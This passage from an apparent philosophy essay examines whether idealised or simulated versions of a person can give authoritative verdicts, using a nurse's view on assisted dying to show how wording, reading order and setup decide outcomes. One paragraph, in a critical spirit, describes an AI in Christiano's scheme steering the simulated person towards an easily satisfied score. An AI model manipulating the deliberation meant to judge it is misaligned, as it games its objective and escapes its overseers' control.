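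Horne also considers letting the ideal selves vote, and suspects that some voting rule could produce a definite winner, perhaps by having each self rank the options and award points. But the real Greenie couldn't calculate the result, and might not be motivated to obey it, since the selves who voted for it could have had incompatible reasons. Horne therefore returns the decision to the real Greenie. If Greenie could survey all the ideal selves and choose which one to be, Greenie should do what that self would recommend.

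### Which differences change the question?

Choosing an idealisation is a lot like choosing a setup, because in both cases someone other than the simulated person decides how long the person thinks, in what order they meet the arguments, and whether they think alone. Carlsmith describes how hard it is to settle on any particular specification. If ten copies of a person think for a thousand years, one can always ask why not a hundred copies, or a billion years.

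But two idealisations can also correspond to different questions, each worth asking. Margaret may want to know what she would think about assisted dying if she were completely calm, and also if she vividly felt what dying patients feel. If she would approve in one state and disapprove in the other, that difference can help her understand how her compassion and her principles conflict. However, she learns nothing about herself from a simulation that approves when "yes" comes first and disapproves when "no" does.

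| Choice | Two ways to make it for Margaret | Can these be different questions worth asking? |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Medical evidence only, or also years of talking with dying patients | Yes |
| State of mind | Calm, or vividly aware of suffering | Yes |
| Company | Thinking alone, or arguing with copies of herself | Yes |
| Order of reading | Catholic ethics before disability-rights arguments, or after | Disputed |
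| Wording of the final question | "Offer assisted dying", or "help patients to end their lives" | Only if the wordings differ in substance |
| Order of the options | "Yes" first, or "no" first | No |
| Model of Margaret | Two programs that fit her recorded behaviour equally well | No |

Reading order is disputed because there are sometimes good reasons to prefer one order. A student who learns statistics before reading medical studies will understand the studies better. Nobody has an equally good reason to put Catholic ethics first or last. If that order determines Margaret's verdict after a century of thought, its influence seems no better than an order effect in a questionnaire. Many of Carlsmith's examples of path dependence are of this kind, and they make it harder to dismiss the objection from many idealised selves as a choice between legitimate questions.

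Once Margaret has specified her question, its conditions are fixed, and any effect they have is part of the answer. Anything that could still vary without changing the question is part of the setup.

### The argument from setup to authority

These distinctions allow a more exact statement of the worry about idealised verdicts:

1. If an idealised Margaret's verdict has authority over the real Margaret, that is because the verdict is Margaret's own.
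2. The verdict changes with features of the setup that have nothing to do with Margaret, the moral case or the question she wants to ask.
3. To the extent that a verdict depends on such features, it isn't Margaret's own.
4. Therefore, to that extent, it has no authority over her.

The setup share can't measure "to that extent" here, because it compares the setup's influence with the differences between people, and there is only one Margaret. A better measure is how many acceptable setups lead to each verdict. The designer's choice of setup rarely matters if Margaret approves in 95 out of 100 of them, but it largely decides what she appears to think if she approves in only 55.

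Someone who believes in moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes will reject the premise that authority comes from the verdict being Margaret's own. They would listen to her idealised self because she is likely to be right. Sensitivity to the setup is still a problem for them, for a different reason. If a share $f$ of the acceptable setups leads to approval and the rest to disapproval, a setup picked at random gives the correct verdict with a probability of either $f$ or $1-f$. Its reliability on this question is therefore at most

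$$\max(f,\; 1-f)$$

If a simulated deliberator approves in 70% of setups, the simulation can't be more than 70% reliable, however wise the deliberator is supposed to be. That might be good enough for some purposes. The article by crazy88 and a co-author distinguishes theories that define a person's good, which need a clear answer in every case, from techniques that help an AI estimate it, which only need to be reasonably accurate.

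The claim that a verdict isn't Margaret's own if it depends on accidents is more controversial, because real people's values also depend on accidents. Margaret may have become a nurse because a friend was applying, and married the man who happened to sit next to her on a train, and these are among the most important facts about who she is. If accidents can shape the real Margaret's values without making them any less hers, perhaps the same is true of an idealised Margaret's verdicts.

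The real Margaret, however, lived through those accidents, made commitments because of them and has to live with the results. She never experienced the idealised Margaret's century of thought, so if one equally good version of it ends in approval and another in disapproval, her history doesn't tie her to either. Carlsmith goes further and holds that people may reject even an idealised self on which every procedure agrees. The third premise is therefore fairly convincing for hypothetical verdicts, though it would be implausible as a claim about everything people value.

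Whether the setup changes an idealised deliberator's verdict is an empirical question that no experiment has answered. The experiments on prompted models measure what current language models write after reading a description of a person and thinking for minutes at most, so they do not directly test Christiano's proposal or ideal adviser theories. They are more directly relevant to Leike's proposal, because it would use language models.

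### Perhaps long deliberation converges

Defenders of these proposals can accept that the setup affects early opinions and hope that its influence disappears with enough thought. Christiano's approach relies on deliberation continuing until it has adequately converged. But a deliberator's view can stop changing while still depending on the setup.

Suppose that one wording leaves Margaret with a 0.6 probability of approving and another with 0.4. If every year of reflection takes her halfway from her current probability to 0.7, then after ten years both runs are at 0.70 to two decimal places, and the wording no longer matters. But reflection might instead strengthen whichever view she already leans towards. A simple rule with this property is

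$$x_{t+1} = 3x_t^2 - 2x_t^3$$

where $x_t$ is her probability of approving after $t$ years. Starting from 0.6, she reaches 0.65 after one year, 0.72 after two and practically 1 after ten. Starting from 0.4, she falls to practically 0. She ends up with a firm view in both runs, but the wording has determined which view it is, and a hundred more years wouldn't change it. Waiting until Margaret stops changing her mind is therefore not enough. The designer has to know that she would reach the same view from different starting points.

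Nobody knows which of these patterns is closer to what centuries of human reflection would do. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that a short delay didn't protect philosophers from framing effects, but this is little evidence of what much more time and much better tools would do. Simulated discussions sometimes reach the same conclusion wherever they start, as many of Jang and colleagues' panels did. But in the Korean reactor debates, every model ended on the opposite side from the real panel. Agreement between runs can come from a tendency that the simulator adds to every run.

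Carlsmith raises a similar possibility for idealised people. Some idea might take over every version of a person as they approached full information, whatever they did to avoid it, and still be wrong in some sense. If value is whatever the procedure outputs, idealising subjectivists may be unable to call this a mistake. Convergence is a serious reply to the argument because it would make the claim about changing verdicts false, but it would not show that what the runs converge on came from Margaret.

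### Perhaps future simulators will be faithful

Christiano's simulated person is closer to an emulation than to a language model with a persona prompt. An emulation is a program that reproduces how a particular person's brain works accurately enough to respond as that person would. If designers could build one, many of the effects described so far should disappear. An emulation of Margaret needs no written description, so there would be no persona format to vary. It also wouldn't favour the word "no" as a result of a company's chatbot training.

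Even some current models, such as Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning, showed little of that bias in Huang's tests. The size of the effects in today's models is therefore a poor predictor of their size in a system that might one day simulate a century of thought.

A faithful emulation would, however, inherit Margaret's own sensitivity to wording and order, which is often considerable in people. Someone would also have to choose her virtual environment, the books in it and the question on the first page. And a program can fit everything Margaret has ever done without reliably predicting what she would do in conditions that no human has experienced. Two programs might match her recorded behaviour equally well and come to disagree after decades alone with a computer. Choosing the simplest program gives a definite answer, but that choice is based on a property of the program, not of Margaret.

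A later version of Christiano's proposal partly avoids this difficulty by relying on the judgments of real people, whom the AI protects while they think. One reason for the change was that hypothetical people very unlike real ones might reach conclusions that are bad, or at least different from ours.

Emulations would also make the problem easier to study, because a designer could return an emulated Margaret to the same state before each wording, which is impossible with the real one. The designer could then test whether her verdict on a question depends on the setup. If it stayed the same across wordings, environments and reading orders, the claim that it depends on the setup would be false for that question.

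### Perhaps a range of verdicts is enough

Idealised selves who disagree about a lot may still agree that some options are bad. Carlsmith notes that hardly any plausible idealised version of a person would devote its resources to eating bricks or torturing cats, so doing those things would be a mistake for that person, even if nothing determines the best alternative. Horne similarly expects voting among ideal selves to rule out some options, even on a pessimistic view in which it fails to settle the most important decisions.

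Suppose a designer runs 40 randomly chosen combinations of an idealisation and a setup for Margaret. In 22, she wants the hospital to offer assisted dying if a second doctor agrees, and in 18 she wants it not to offer assisted dying at all. She never wants it to drop the check on whether patients are competent to decide. The board can say, with 95% confidence, that at most about 7% of the acceptable combinations would lead her to drop the check. The board would be unwise to treat the 22 to 18 split as a verdict, since a slightly different list of acceptable setups could reverse it.

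This is probably the best reply to the argument. It grants that the setup can decide between the remaining options, and it keeps the authority of whatever all setups have in common. But testing more setups can only add to the remaining options. A designer who tests few setups will rule out too much, and one who accepts very strange setups may rule out nothing. On a yes-or-no question, both answers may remain, leaving the board no closer to a decision.

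Anyone who acts only on shared verdicts, as Yudkowsky proposes for humanity as a whole, must also decide what to do when people disagree. If a hospital changes nothing without agreement, disagreement favours its existing policy. Two towns with identical residents could then have opposite policies on assisted dying because one town's hospital began offering it last year. The rule may be sensible for a cautious institution, but it comes from whoever designed the procedure.

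Disagreement between idealised selves also matters less if all of them would do better than the actual person. If every idealised Margaret noticed a flaw in the hospital's safeguards that the real one missed, the board would have good reason to listen to any of them about that flaw.

### Who controls the setup?

If the verdict depends on the setup, whoever controls the setup can choose the verdict. This doesn't require dishonesty. Suppose only 20% of the acceptable setups lead an idealised Margaret to approve, and a designer who favours assisted dying keeps revising the setup until the verdict seems reasonable. The chance that at least one of ten independently chosen setups produces approval is

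$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

The designer may sincerely believe that the earlier versions contained errors, and they probably did. The last version probably did too, but the designer had no reason to look for errors in a result that seemed right.

Ordinary simulations are open to the same manipulation, but a poll can expose it. With an idealised deliberator, even a bizarre verdict is weak evidence that something has gone wrong. Carlsmith imagines meeting a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light and admits that he can't explain their appeal. This being may have understood something precious or may have gone badly wrong, and the ordinary Carlsmith can't tell which. A designer who can't tell either can accept the verdicts they like as wisdom and dismiss the others as malfunctions.

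In Christiano's scheme, the AI itself might try to gain control. Its goal is to maximise a score that the simulated person defines, so it would benefit from steering that person's deliberation towards a definition that is easy to satisfy. The simulated person would therefore have to work without input from the AI, at least until they understood it well enough to consult it safely.

The fairest solution seems to be to give control to the person whose values are at stake, and Horne's account suggests a way to do this. The designer would show the real Margaret several idealised versions of herself, with their verdicts, their reasons and the conditions each deliberated under, and let her decide which to trust. Horne acknowledges that this resolves the disagreement only if she would make a definite choice, which is uncertain because the real Margaret is as open to order effects as anyone. She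 might choose the first idealised self she meets, or the one whose position sounds kinder.

The designer could test Margaret's choice by showing her the same idealised selves in different orders and under different descriptions. If she kept choosing the same one, there would be good reason to call the choice her own. If she didn't, asking another idealised self which one to choose would only raise the same question. She could still take advice from all of them and decide for herself, which is roughly how Carlsmith thinks people should treat their idealised selves.
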